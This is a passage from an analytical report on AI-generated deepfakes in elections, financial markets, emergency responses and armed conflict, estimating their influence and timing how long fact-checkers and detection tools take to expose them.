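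A second video, styled as a newscast, targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It attributed an allegation to Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier. She told the Associated Press (AP) that the claims were "completely made up". MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), which carries the AP's story, reports that X had removed the first posts of both videos but that copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. The forensics expert Hany Farid thought the Talarico video was probably AI-generated and called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

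Both targets, James Talarico and Sherrod Brown, won their Senate races. CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) projected Talarico's victory over Ken Paxton. Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026) reported that Talarico led by 20 points with 69% of the vote counted, while Brown led 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% counted. These counts were partial, so the final margins may differ.

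Researchers who follow Storm-1516 had expected more fakes about voting and ballots around Election Day. The rumours described in AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) instead grew from a real malfunction of a ballot scanner in Westchester County, New York, which prompted baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes. A month after the election, there seems to be no published estimate of how many votes the Russia-linked videos changed.

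### The cases together

| Vote | Fake first appeared | First known denial or finding | Action against the fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 30 September 2023 | 28 September, 12:05 | 28 September, 15:58 | Facebook labelled it and Telegram left it up | The target's party came second |
| New Hampshire primary, 23 January 2024 | 21 January | 22 January | None possible once people had taken the calls | Biden, whose voice the forger copied, won |
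| Buenos Aires, 18 May 2025 | 17 May, evening | 17 May, at night | Electoral court ordered X to remove it | The candidate it favoured came first |
| Ireland, 24 October 2025 | 21 October | By 22 October | Meta removed the account, with the clip online for almost 12 hours | The target won |
| Bangladesh, 12 February 2026 | Final days of the campaign | Rumor Scanner, date not given | None mentioned by Graphika | Bangladesh Nationalist Party won |
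| Texas, 3 November 2026 | 20 October | By 22 October | X suspended the first account by late on 21 October, but copies remained | The target won |
| Ohio, 3 November 2026 | By 27 October | By 28 October | X removed the first post, but copies remained | The target won |

In the cases with usable times, someone denied or exposed the fake before Election Day, usually within a day or two, but removal and the reach of corrections fell short. The table includes only cases that journalists and researchers noticed. It would omit a fake that nobody exposed before the vote, or ever, so it probably makes checking look faster than it is.

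The results column is a poor measure of influence. A fake that takes one percentage point from its target does the same damage whether the target wins by ten points or loses by half a point. But where the target won, the fake did not hand victory to the other side. It could have decided the race only by backfiring and bringing the target sympathy votes, which is conceivable in Ohio, where the margin was under two points, but far-fetched in Ireland. Slovakia and Buenos Aires are the cases where a fake might have swung the result the way its maker presumably wanted.

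### Did a deepfake swing the Slovak election?

A week after Slovakia's election, *The Times* asked in a headline whether it was the first "swung by deepfakes", and people have associated the case with that idea ever since. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that this reading greatly overstates the recording's influence.

The claim was persuasive largely because Šimečka seemed to be ahead in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that many of Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and refuse to answer, so the polls probably understated his vote. Moreover, exit polls question people who have already voted. If the recording had turned people away from Šimečka on Thursday or Friday, Saturday's exit polls would already have shown the loss. A gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a sign of bad polling and not evidence that the recording changed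 votes.

They also explain why Fico's message appealed to so many people. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, 69% believed that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment, and only 18% trusted their government. A politician who promised to stop arming Ukraine already had a large audience before anyone cloned Šimečka's voice.

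Long-standing attitudes are a persuasive explanation of why Smer was popular enough to get about a fifth of the vote, but they can't show whether it gained or lost a point between Thursday and Saturday. Some of the same attitudes would also have made the recording more effective. More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation, and the recording offered them an example. De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge this, writing that it is hard to imagine more fertile ground for the deepfake.

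De Nadal and Jančárik are also wary of the opposite mistake, playing down misinformation. Researchers who do this often cite studies showing that most people see little of it. But those studies cover a limited range of countries, and it is hard for them to track material in private messaging, including on Telegram, where Slovak pro-Russian propaganda had become established. The pair add that politicians can bring a fake to people who would never have looked for it. Fico said nothing about the recording, but other well-known politicians shared it.

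The available view counts make it very unlikely that the recording kept Progressive Slovakia out of first place. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who investigated it, put the total at more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček's posts, and mentioned another 30,000 from an Instagram post. Kőváry Sólymos reports over 13,000 on Harabin's Telegram channel. If these figures don't overlap, they add up to about 143,000 views, including repeat views.

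Smer finished roughly 148,000 votes ahead. Each voter who switches from the second party to the first changes the gap by two, so for the recording to account for Smer's lead, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia to Fico's Smer because of it. Progressive Slovakia would then have had about 20% support without the fake. If the recording's audience had resembled the electorate, about 360,000 voters would have had to hear it, and every Progressive Slovakia supporter among them would have had to switch to Smer. If some had stayed home instead, the audience would have had to be larger still. But the people who follow Harabin and Marček were probably much less likely than other Slovaks to be planning to vote for a pro-Western liberal.

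The election also determined which parties could form a majority. Fico's Smer formed a government with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, and together they held 79 of the 150 seats. The Slovak National Party had cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by only about 18,600 votes, and without it Smer and Hlas would probably have fallen just short of a majority. There is no evidence that the recording about rigged votes brought this small nationalist party that many extra supporters. But 18,600 is much smaller than 74,000, and small enough that the unmeasured part of the audience matters.

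### How much of an election's audience do fakes get?

Slovakia is a single case, famous for its timing. Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025 offers more systematic evidence. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April and ran them through an automatic detector. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including artwork and edited logos.

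The detector flagged 5.9% of the images. On a test set from the same platforms, it had correctly classified 99.2% of real images but only 77.9% of fakes. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 6.6% of the images were AI-generated, and around one in eight of the flagged images was real.

A second AI model sorted the flagged images by their apparent message. Almost half (49.4%) were harmless political jokes or unrelated to politics. On X, 7.9% of the images were AI-generated, but they drew only 0.5% of the views, and those that Livernoche and colleagues classed as politically harmful drew 0.1%. Most accounts that posted many AI-generated images had few followers. Realistic fabricated scenes that could pass for news were rarer than most other kinds but drew more views than openly defamatory or hateful images.

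These findings are strong evidence against the idea that AI images flooded Canadian voters, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single late fake. The study covered only still images, so it would have missed the Slovak recording, the Irish bulletin, the New Hampshire call and both of the American videos. It also left out Facebook, where the Slovak and Irish fakes spread most, as well as private messages and any account with fewer than 100 followers. The account that posted the Talarico videos had few followers at the start and might have been excluded. A weekly average can also hide a surge in views on one afternoon. A fake that gets 0.1% of a week's views is negligible if those views are scattered, but less so if they come from voters in one close district on the day before they vote.

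Election fakes may not generally arrive late. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes posted on social media between May and December 2024, around the US presidential election. The study found exceptionally high numbers on six days, all between 14 and 20 August, more than ten weeks before the vote. Those days account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes.

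Postiglione and colleagues link such bursts to forthcoming campaign events, in this case the Democratic convention. Another possible cause is a new image generator with few restrictions, which Elon Musk's company xAI released to paying users of X on 13 August, the day before the cluster begins. People may have been trying it out. Most of these items were images, and many were probably closer to memes than to the calculated forgeries in the game-theory model, where forgers have a reason to wait. The method also makes a late rise hard to see. A day needed at least ten new items to count as exceptional, a threshold that the August burst had raised, and the collection excludes 59 items that were no longer online when the researchers looked. If platforms removed deceptive fakes more quickly near the election, some of the missing items may date from then.

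### What nobody recorded

To work out how many votes a fake changed, a researcher needs to know who saw it before voting and what they would have done otherwise. View counts don't show either. They include repeat viewers, foreigners, children and people who have already voted, and some are artificially inflated. Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that posts by another Russian network, Matryoshka, gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Someone had evidently inflated the figures. Nobody has shown that the same was done for the Talarico video, which had more than 1.3 million views on one post according to Meduza, but a high view count on X is no longer good evidence of a large audience.

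Other counts are too low. CrowdTangle, which researchers then used to search Facebook, did not cover ordinary personal profiles, where the Slovak recording mainly spread. A search of the pages, public groups and verified profiles it did cover found only 20 posts about the video in the last week of September. Chain emails and closed Telegram groups have no public counts.

With a margin like Ireland's, none of this matters, because no plausible audience would have been large enough. With a close result, everything depends on it. Take a race that a candidate loses by one percentage point after a fake that pushes voters towards the opponent. Half a percent of all voters would have had to switch:

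| Share of voters who saw the fake before voting | Share of those viewers who must switch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

The first row is close to impossible and the last is easy to believe. If nobody knows whether the fake reached 1% of voters or 20%, nobody can say whether it decided the election. Surveys are little help with effects of this size, since an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. On the day the Slovak recording appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service also publicly accused the United States of interfering to help Progressive Slovakia, and the fake about beer tax was in circulation too. A late fall in the party's support could have come from any of these.

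A late fake may affect turnout rather than change minds. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, told NPR that late posts of this kind aim to influence who votes by stirring up anger or fear. A candidate loses one vote when a supporter stays home and the equivalent of two when a supporter defects to the main rival, but getting a supporter to stay home may be much easier.

Researchers could still estimate how the fake Biden call in New Hampshire affected turnout, because phone companies keep records of calls and the state records who voted. If the caller chose numbers more or less at random from a longer list of Democrats, a researcher with access to both sets of records could compare turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not. For the Slovak recording, only the platforms ever held comparable records, and nobody held them for the copies that circulated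 by email.

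## Fakes that move markets or trigger emergency responses

Markets and emergency responses leave better records than elections do, so it is easier to tell what happened after a fake appeared, though not always why. A stock exchange logs every trade, and a railway records when it closes and reopens a line. An election gives researchers one result to study and no record of who saw what.

### The Pentagon picture, minute by minute

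A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, showing a column of dark smoke beside a pale building, spread on Monday 22 May 2023. According to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*, it first appeared on Facebook. Nobody seems to have found out who made it.

Blue check marks helped the picture spread on Twitter (now X). The mark had once meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account, but by then almost anyone could buy one with a subscription. Saliba (2023) reports in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* that a verified account calling itself a news organisation shared the picture around 8:42 a.m. The Donut (2023), a newsletter, names another verified account, "Bloomberg Feed", which falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News. The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers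 and later deleted its tweet, according to an AP fact-check carried by TribLive.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:42 a.m. | A verified account shares the picture (assuming that the reported time is New York time) |
| 9:30 | The stock market opens |
| Between 9:30 and 10:10 | The picture spreads widely |
| Shortly after 10:00 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops to its low for the session |
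| Just before 10:30 | The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, says that there has been no explosion |

The sources differ on when the picture began to spread widely. AP's fact-check, carried by the Dumas Clarion, says it spread just after the market opened. The Donut gives the time as 10:00, and Science Times (2023), citing the broadcaster CNA, mentions two tweets at 10:09 that drew more than 500,000 views within hours. A later start fits best with PolitiFact's report that local authorities had debunked the story within 20 minutes.

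If Saliba's 8:42 is New York time, verification took at least an hour and three quarters from the picture's first appearance. For most of that time hardly anyone was looking at the picture, and nobody with the authority to deny it had any reason to.

Ordinary users doubted the picture before the authorities spoke or at about the same time. One person who had posted it wrote 11 minutes later that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack. In a tweet reproduced in The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that the fence merged into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted pictures or claimed to have seen anything. The lack of witnesses is the stronger argument, because a real explosion beside the Pentagon on a Monday morning would have produced hundreds of photographs. The official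 denial, which Michigan Public (2023) describes as a joint statement by the fire department and the Pentagon's police, settled the matter without any analysis of the picture.

### How far the market fell, and why

AP, Snopes and Science Times roughly agree on the size of the fall in the S&P 500. AP called it a "modest" 0.3%, Snopes gives 0.26% four minutes after one prominent tweet, and Science Times gives ten points in five minutes, or 0.24% with the index near 4,190. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, claimed a fall of 30 points, or about 0.7%, and a "$500 billion market cap swing" in a tweet that WSB-TV reproduced. The companies in the index were then worth roughly $35 trillion, so a 0.3% fall comes to about $105 billion. Getting to $500 billion apparently requires using the larger fall and counting the money twice, on the way down and on the way back up.

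The length of the dip matters more because it helps show what ended it. The Donut describes a half-hour slide and a recovery minutes after the denial. CNN reported at the time that the Dow Jones average, another index of large companies, fell about 80 points from 10:06 and had fully recovered by 10:13. Snopes and Science Times describe short, sharp falls, which fit CNN's version better. If CNN's version is right, prices had recovered about a quarter of an hour before the fire department said anything, and traders had corrected the error themselves. The fall would also have begun before the 10:09 tweets, so earlier posts must have set it off.

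The case that the picture caused the fall rests on timing, and Snopes says only that it "may have". The S&P 500 often moves by 0.3% in a morning, and investors that day were also following tense negotiations over the US government's debt limit. However, AP reported, in text carried by Dogwood, that gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose, as they usually do when investors are frightened. The fall in shares, the rise in safe assets and the quick reversal of both make the picture the most likely cause, but proving it would require asking the people who sold.

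### A stolen account and no picture

Ten years earlier, a single false sentence had moved the market about three times as far. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from AP's Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow fell by about 1% within roughly two minutes. AP staff quickly announced the hack, and the index had recovered by about 1:13. Reuters put the temporary loss in the value of S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion.

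The hackers who stole AP's password used no AI and no picture. A fake image would have added little, because the account had almost two million followers and professional investors had good reason to trust it. The Pentagon posts came from accounts that only resembled news organisations, and the picture helped to make up for their missing reputation.

The comparison is imperfect because an injured president is worse news than smoke near a large office building, and traders who remembered 2013 may have been slower to sell in 2023. A stolen account also has a drawback for the attacker, since its owner can immediately say with authority that the message is false. AP even had reporters at the White House. With an anonymous picture, someone first has to work out who can credibly deny it.

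### Programs that read the news

Many commentators blamed the speed of the 2013 fall on trading software that reads the news. Suppose a program sells when the words "explosion" and "White House" appear together in a message from a trusted source. It matches the words, looks up the sender in its list of sources and places the order, all in a fraction of a second. Looking up the sender is the only verification, so a message from a trusted source's stolen account passes.

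Other programs can make the fall worse without reading anything. Some sell because the price is dropping. Market-making programs, which continually offer to buy and sell, tend to withdraw or lower their offers when prices move sharply. That leaves fewer buyers, so each further sale pushes the price down more.

This kind of trading happens too quickly for any check on the facts. The first sales happen before a person has read the message. A quick denial can still influence the people and programs deciding over the next few minutes whether to sell as well.

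It is hard to say how much of the 2013 fall came from automated trading. Bloomberg had added tweets to its trading terminals only weeks before, so a human trader could also have seen AP's message there and sold within seconds. The fall after the Pentagon picture took four or five minutes, which is slow for software. Programs may well have joined in, perhaps reacting to the captions or to the price, but there seem to be no published trading records that identify them.

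An accident in September 2008 shows how automation can spread false news. Google's news software picked up a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy and treated it as current. A financial newsletter then put the story on Bloomberg's terminals. Shares in the airline's parent company lost about three quarters of their value within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They still closed down 11%, although by then anyone could have known that the story was from 2002.

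### Who loses when the price recovers

After a complete recovery, investors who did nothing are back where they started, but those who traded may have lost or gained money. Someone who owns 1,000 shares at $100, sells them at $99.70 and buys them back at $100 has lost $300, plus any fees. The buyer who paid $99.70 and kept the shares has gained the same amount.

Investors can lose money to a fake they never saw. Many leave a stop-loss order with their broker, an instruction to sell automatically if the price drops to a set level. Such an order can turn a two-minute dip into a permanent loss before the investor notices. Borrowing to buy shares makes the loss larger. A trader who holds $10 of shares for every $1 of their own money loses a tenth of that money in a 1% fall, and the broker may then sell the shares while the price is still down.

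The billions in the headlines are therefore a poor guide to the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that $5 billion of shares changed hands during the Pentagon dip, at prices averaging 0.15% below what they would otherwise have been. The sellers would have lost $7.5 million to the buyers, while the market had fallen by $105 billion on paper. A forger who had bet on a fall beforehand could have made some of that $7.5 million, but there is no public evidence that anyone did so in 2023.

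### A resignation letter and an energy drink

On 22 July 2025 a fake letter announcing the resignation of Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, circulated on X. Senator Mike Lee of Utah shared it and then deleted his post. Garbled lettering in the letter's official seal suggested that an AI image generator had made it. The S&P 500 closed slightly up that day, at a record high, so any dip the letter caused was brief.

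Investors did care whether Powell stayed. Six days earlier, established news organisations with sources in Washington had reported that President Trump was considering firing him, and the index fell by more than half a percent before Trump said this was highly unlikely. A genuine resignation would have appeared almost immediately on the Federal Reserve's website and every news service, so a trader who found nothing there had a good reason not to sell.

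OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage* (2026) describes a video that a social media operator in Shenzhen made with AI tools. The video claimed that the founder of Dongpeng, a Chinese maker of energy drinks, did not drink his own product. According to the summary, which is AI-generated, the video caused the company to lose more than 70 billion yuan in market value. This is the largest figure attached to a market fake in 2026, but also one of the least reliable. Police detained the operator.

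The 70 billion yuan loss can't have happened in one afternoon. Shares on Shanghai's main board, where most of Dongpeng's shares trade, can normally fall by no more than 10% a day, so a one-day loss of that size would require a company worth 700 billion yuan, several times what Dongpeng was worth in 2025. The fall must have built up over days or weeks, while investors also had sales figures, competitors and the general market to consider. The video may have contributed, but even the timing is weak evidence that it did. Its claim about what a man drinks at home is also harder to disprove than the Pentagon claim, which a fire department could check by looking at the building.

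### The bridge at Lancaster

Oxley argues in *How AI hoaxes could move markets* that people think of disinformation as long, complex political campaigns and overlook how much a quick hoax can do. His example is the fake photograph of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. The photograph's effect on trains is well documented, but the market hoax Oxley describes is still hypothetical.

*U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail became aware of the image at 00:30 on 4 December 2025, at most a few hours after an earthquake. After an inspection, the line was fully open again by around 02:00. Thirty-two services were delayed, some as far away as Scotland.

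The transport minister Lord Hendy described the procedure in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces. Network Rail treated the photograph like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases its staff caution or stop trains and send someone to look, while consulting drivers, CCTV and the sensors that monitor structures. Hendy was describing general practice, so it isn't clear which of these sources helped at Lancaster. Abo Marq writes that Network Rail fell for a hoax, which seems unfair, because controllers can stop trains as a precaution without believing the picture.

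Network Rail needed about 90 minutes to establish that the bridge was sound, and the photograph's origin made no difference to the railway. Almost two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, still described the photograph as unverified and the use of AI as only suspected. A BBC journalist had run the picture through a chatbot, which found signs of AI. Naomi Owusu, who runs a digital publishing company, noticed oddly fresh-looking rubble, a missing metal fence and a house that seemed to be in the wrong place, but she said that none of these details proved anything on its own.

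The timing limited the disruption. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) cites a rail expert who told the BBC that the trains running at that time are mostly freight and sleeper services, and that sleepers go slowly enough to make up lost time. The same 90-minute halt on a weekday afternoon would have affected far more people. British Transport Police said they knew of the incident but were not investigating, so whoever made the photograph has faced no consequences.

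### An audience of one

A fake can trigger an emergency response without spreading. A man in Qinghai, China, used AI to make a photograph of himself in the Yellow River so that his wife would think he was attempting suicide. Police launched a full-scale search and later detained him, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026).

PetaPixel describes a TikTok trend with similar results. People use AI to add a homeless stranger to a photograph of their home, then prank others with the image. The police department in Yonkers, New York, warned that officers rush to the resulting calls and may burst in on a family to arrest an intruder who doesn't exist.

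Fact-checkers and platforms can do very little here. A fact-checker will probably never see a picture that one person sends to another, and the police can't wait for an analysis while somebody may be drowning. The model of views and corrections set out earlier doesn't apply to such cases, because only one frightened relative sees the picture.

### Labelled and unlabelled disasters in China

Chinese police and state media have publicised a series of cases of invented disasters. In the Chongqing case, the publisher of the bridge-collapse video had labelled it as AI-generated. The detention lasted six days, according to the title of the state media report that Wu and colleagues cite. They give no figures for views or emergency calls, and it is unknown how many people the video alarmed or how many of those had noticed the label.

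In July 2026 another bridge video seemed to show a bus that had broken through the railing of the Nansha Bridge in southern China and landed on a pier, with a small lorry then falling on top of it. This clip also had a visible mark, a watermark in the corner naming the AI tool Doubao, but a small mark like that is easy to miss on a phone. The characters of the bridge's name were also deformed. The clip still caused concern, according to 千龙网's *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026), though traffic on the real bridge was running normally.

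The best evidence that such a video affected people's decisions comes from the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, a tourist site with a glass-bottomed bridge. On 26 April 2026, shortly before the May holiday, a fake video circulated of the bridge breaking and visitors falling from it. 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), a reprinted police ministry statement, says that many people phoned the site to ask whether it was true. They had time to check because their trips were still days away. It is not known how many others cancelled without checking. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) adds that the video's maker, surnamed Ma, wanted followers and had captioned it with advice to stay at home.

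Police can reach a finding quickly when they can inspect the place in question. On 5 October 2026 a blogger in Leshan posted an AI-generated picture of a collapsed building, which the blogger's daughter had made. Police had declared it false by 7 October at the latest, according to 中华网's *警方辟谣四川五通桥一处楼房垮掉 AI生成图片引发关注* (2026). Almost all of these accounts come from the police, who have an interest in presenting the rumours as dangerous and their own response as effective, so words such as "panic" in them are not measurements of how the public reacted.

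Verification takes longer when the disaster is real and only the footage is fake, because confirming that the disaster happened does not show whether the footage is genuine. On 2 February 2026, a bridge under construction in Jiangsu province collapsed into a river, killing five people. The next day somebody posted a video that supposedly showed the collapse, and a local television station in Inner Mongolia used parts of it in a news segment before deleting its post. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, concluded in *False* (2026) that the video was probably AI-generated from a photograph taken during construction. It reached that conclusion on 12 February, nine days after the video appeared.

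### Fakes in armed conflict

Verification is even harder in war, because outsiders often can't reach the place and both armies have reasons to lie. In May 2025, during several days of fighting between India and Pakistan, a video appeared to show the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Someone had used AI to replace his words in footage of an older press conference. Bellingcat exposed the video on 9 May, about a day after it began to spread. By then it had almost 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets had reported the admission as fact. There is no public evidence that a commander on either side acted on it.

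On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and a short clip resembling security-camera footage appeared to show the explosion at the gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it, and international news organisations used it too, before specialists concluded that it was probably AI-generated. The full explanation took more than three months. In October Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the clip to a network of fake accounts that had posted it while the attack was still under way. The clip can't have misled Sa'ar's government into a military decision, because that government had ordered the strike, but it gave the public false evidence of an attack that did happen.

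Officials have more often acted against the people who post such material. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) mentions fake war reports among the items for which police in Gansu and Henan issued warnings and penalties. These police actions are a documented official reaction, but they are very different from a general moving troops because of a deepfake.

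### Could a fake start a war?

In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), Daniel Byman and colleagues argue that governments and armed groups could use deepfakes to forge orders, confuse troops or justify a war. The fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told his soldiers to surrender was an unsuccessful attempt of this kind. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, examines how false material on social media could mislead leaders during a nuclear crisis or put them under pressure from an angry public. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves a president only minutes to decide, less time than fact-checkers usually need to verify a disputed video.

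Nobody has publicly documented a case in which synthetic media led to an attack or a change in nuclear readiness. The nearest precedent involved plain text. In December 2016 a website published a fake story in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange did not escalate.

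A fake can provoke a tweet much more easily than a missile launch. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, which then showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. A video posted online would start outside the warning system, and its forger would have to fool the same sensors. The more plausible danger is a fake that arrives during a real crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and a sensor then gives an ambiguous reading.

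## How long it takes to establish that a clip is fake

Unlike NORAD's officers, someone checking a clip from social media has no sensors to consult. They start with only the clip, often a poor copy, and have to find any other evidence themselves. Wu and colleagues' diagram of the race between reposting and checking has no time scale. Adding one is difficult because researchers have timed the software to the millisecond but have hardly timed the people who check clips.

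### One clip, step by step

The Slovak recording of September 2023 is a good clip to follow because several of its times are publicly known to the minute. The table adds figures from elsewhere where available.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the clip | 3 h 40 min before AFP started on the Slovak recording; a median of one day for deepfake incidents generally |
| Obtaining the best copy | No measurement |
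| Running a classifier | 0.2 to 22 seconds for an image; about 2 seconds for ten seconds of video |
| Expert examination | 1.5 to 5 minutes per question in a research project; no measurement for real cases |
| Locating the source | No measurement |
| Contacting the person shown | 38 minutes in Slovakia, from the reporter receiving the link to her newspaper's denial |
| Writing and publishing | No separate measurement; AFP took 6 h 6 min from starting work to publication |

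The one-day median comes from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. The median is only a rough guide to how long discovery takes, because the database leaves out fakes that nobody reported.

Once checkers have found a clip, they want the earliest copy they can get. Platforms and messaging apps recompress uploaded files, which destroys some of the fine detail that detectors rely on and often strips out the metadata. The Slovak video still had its metadata, but checkers often receive clips without it. The human rights organisation Witness runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists since March 2023. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025), who work at Witness, describe two files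 that reached the specialists as re-recordings. A leaked audio message attributed to the former Bolivian president Evo Morales had been recorded while playing on another device, and a clip of Israeli strikes in Tehran had been filmed from a monitor showing security-camera footage.

Running detection software is the quick part of verification. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a prototype that took 2.1 seconds to judge ten seconds of video and mark suspicious areas. The browser extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026) checks a claim in 8 to 17 seconds, including the time to search for evidence and, for controversial claims, to search again.

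The figures in minutes for expert examination come from *Beyond Static Artifacts* (2026), whose volunteers checked questions and answers about forged faces in videos. Easy questions took 1.5 minutes on average and the hardest took five. The volunteers were checking existing answers, whereas a forensic specialist starts a real case without any and must then explain the result to a journalist. Witness describes the Force's analysis as timely, but Wojciak and anlen discuss more than a dozen of its cases without saying how long any of them took.

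Finding the source can settle a case, though a forger who wants to stay hidden won't admit to making the fake. In 2025 a picture circulated that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP's fact-checkers traced it to a web developer who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator. RNZ (2025), which carried AFP's report, says the picture had drawn over a million views but does not say how long the search took.

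AFP's six hours covered everything from the first look to the published analysis. The slowest detector in the table would have taken about a thousandth of that time, so a faster one would have saved almost nothing. AFP would have finished 3 hours and 40 minutes earlier if it had started when the first post appeared. Other independent checks took longer, measured from when the fake appeared. Bellingcat took about a day on the Pakistani army spokesman, Annie Lab took nine days on the bridge in Jiangsu, and Citizen Lab took over three months to fully explain the Evin prison clip. These outlets chose their cases and didn't all face a deadline, so the figures are examples rather than an average.

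Some checks never produce a finding. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tests detectors on real political deepfakes, notes that outside fact-checks cover only a modest share of the items in its source database, and that many of those fact-checks end in the verdict "unclear either way". An average turnaround time that counts only checks that produce a finding will look too short.

### Fast detectors and good ones

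The classifier times for images come from *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which sent 100 images to five commercial detection services and timed their responses. The mean times ranged from 175 milliseconds to 21.9 seconds. The images were deliberately difficult, and 78 of them were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, about the size of a thumbnail.

| Service | Mean response time | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
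|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.175 s | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 1.1 s | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 1.7 s | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 5.3 s | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 21.9 s | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |

The six researchers who ranked these commercial products all list universities or colleges in Portugal and India, and none lists a detection company, so there is no visible conflict of interest. The ranking still calls for caution because the test was small and the researchers ran each image through each service only once. The scoring may also have favored the winner, Neural Defend. It runs several checks on an image, and Deshmukh and colleagues counted whichever check gave the highest probability of a fake. That rule makes a "fake" verdict more likely, which is an advantage when 79 of the 100 images are fake.

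Three of the five services missed most of the fakes, partly because of a badly chosen threshold. A detector gives each image a score, and the tests counted anything above 50% as fake. TruthScan's scores were informative, since a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen real photograph about 92% of the time. But most fakes scored below 50%. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, at the risk of flagging some real photographs. A fact-checker with one clip can't work out a better threshold the way researchers with 100 labelled images can.

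The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because a detector that wrongly flags 13% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 21 of them. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of real photographs, it would have to be tested on about 3,000 of them without an error.

### What a score leaves open

In spring 2026, NewsGuard tested five detectors on 45 images related to the war between the United States and Iran (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). The set consisted of 15 authentic news images and two edited versions of each. One version had better lighting and a blurred background, while the other changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

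Together, the detectors labelled authentic photographs as AI-generated 13.33% of the time. ScamAI mislabelled six of the 15, while Hive and Sightengine mislabelled none. Sightengine, however, detected only five of the 15 seriously altered images. This fits the results in VendorBench, where Hive and Sightengine never labelled a real photograph as fake but missed most of the fakes. The detectors gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images, so using several of them didn't produce a clear answer either.

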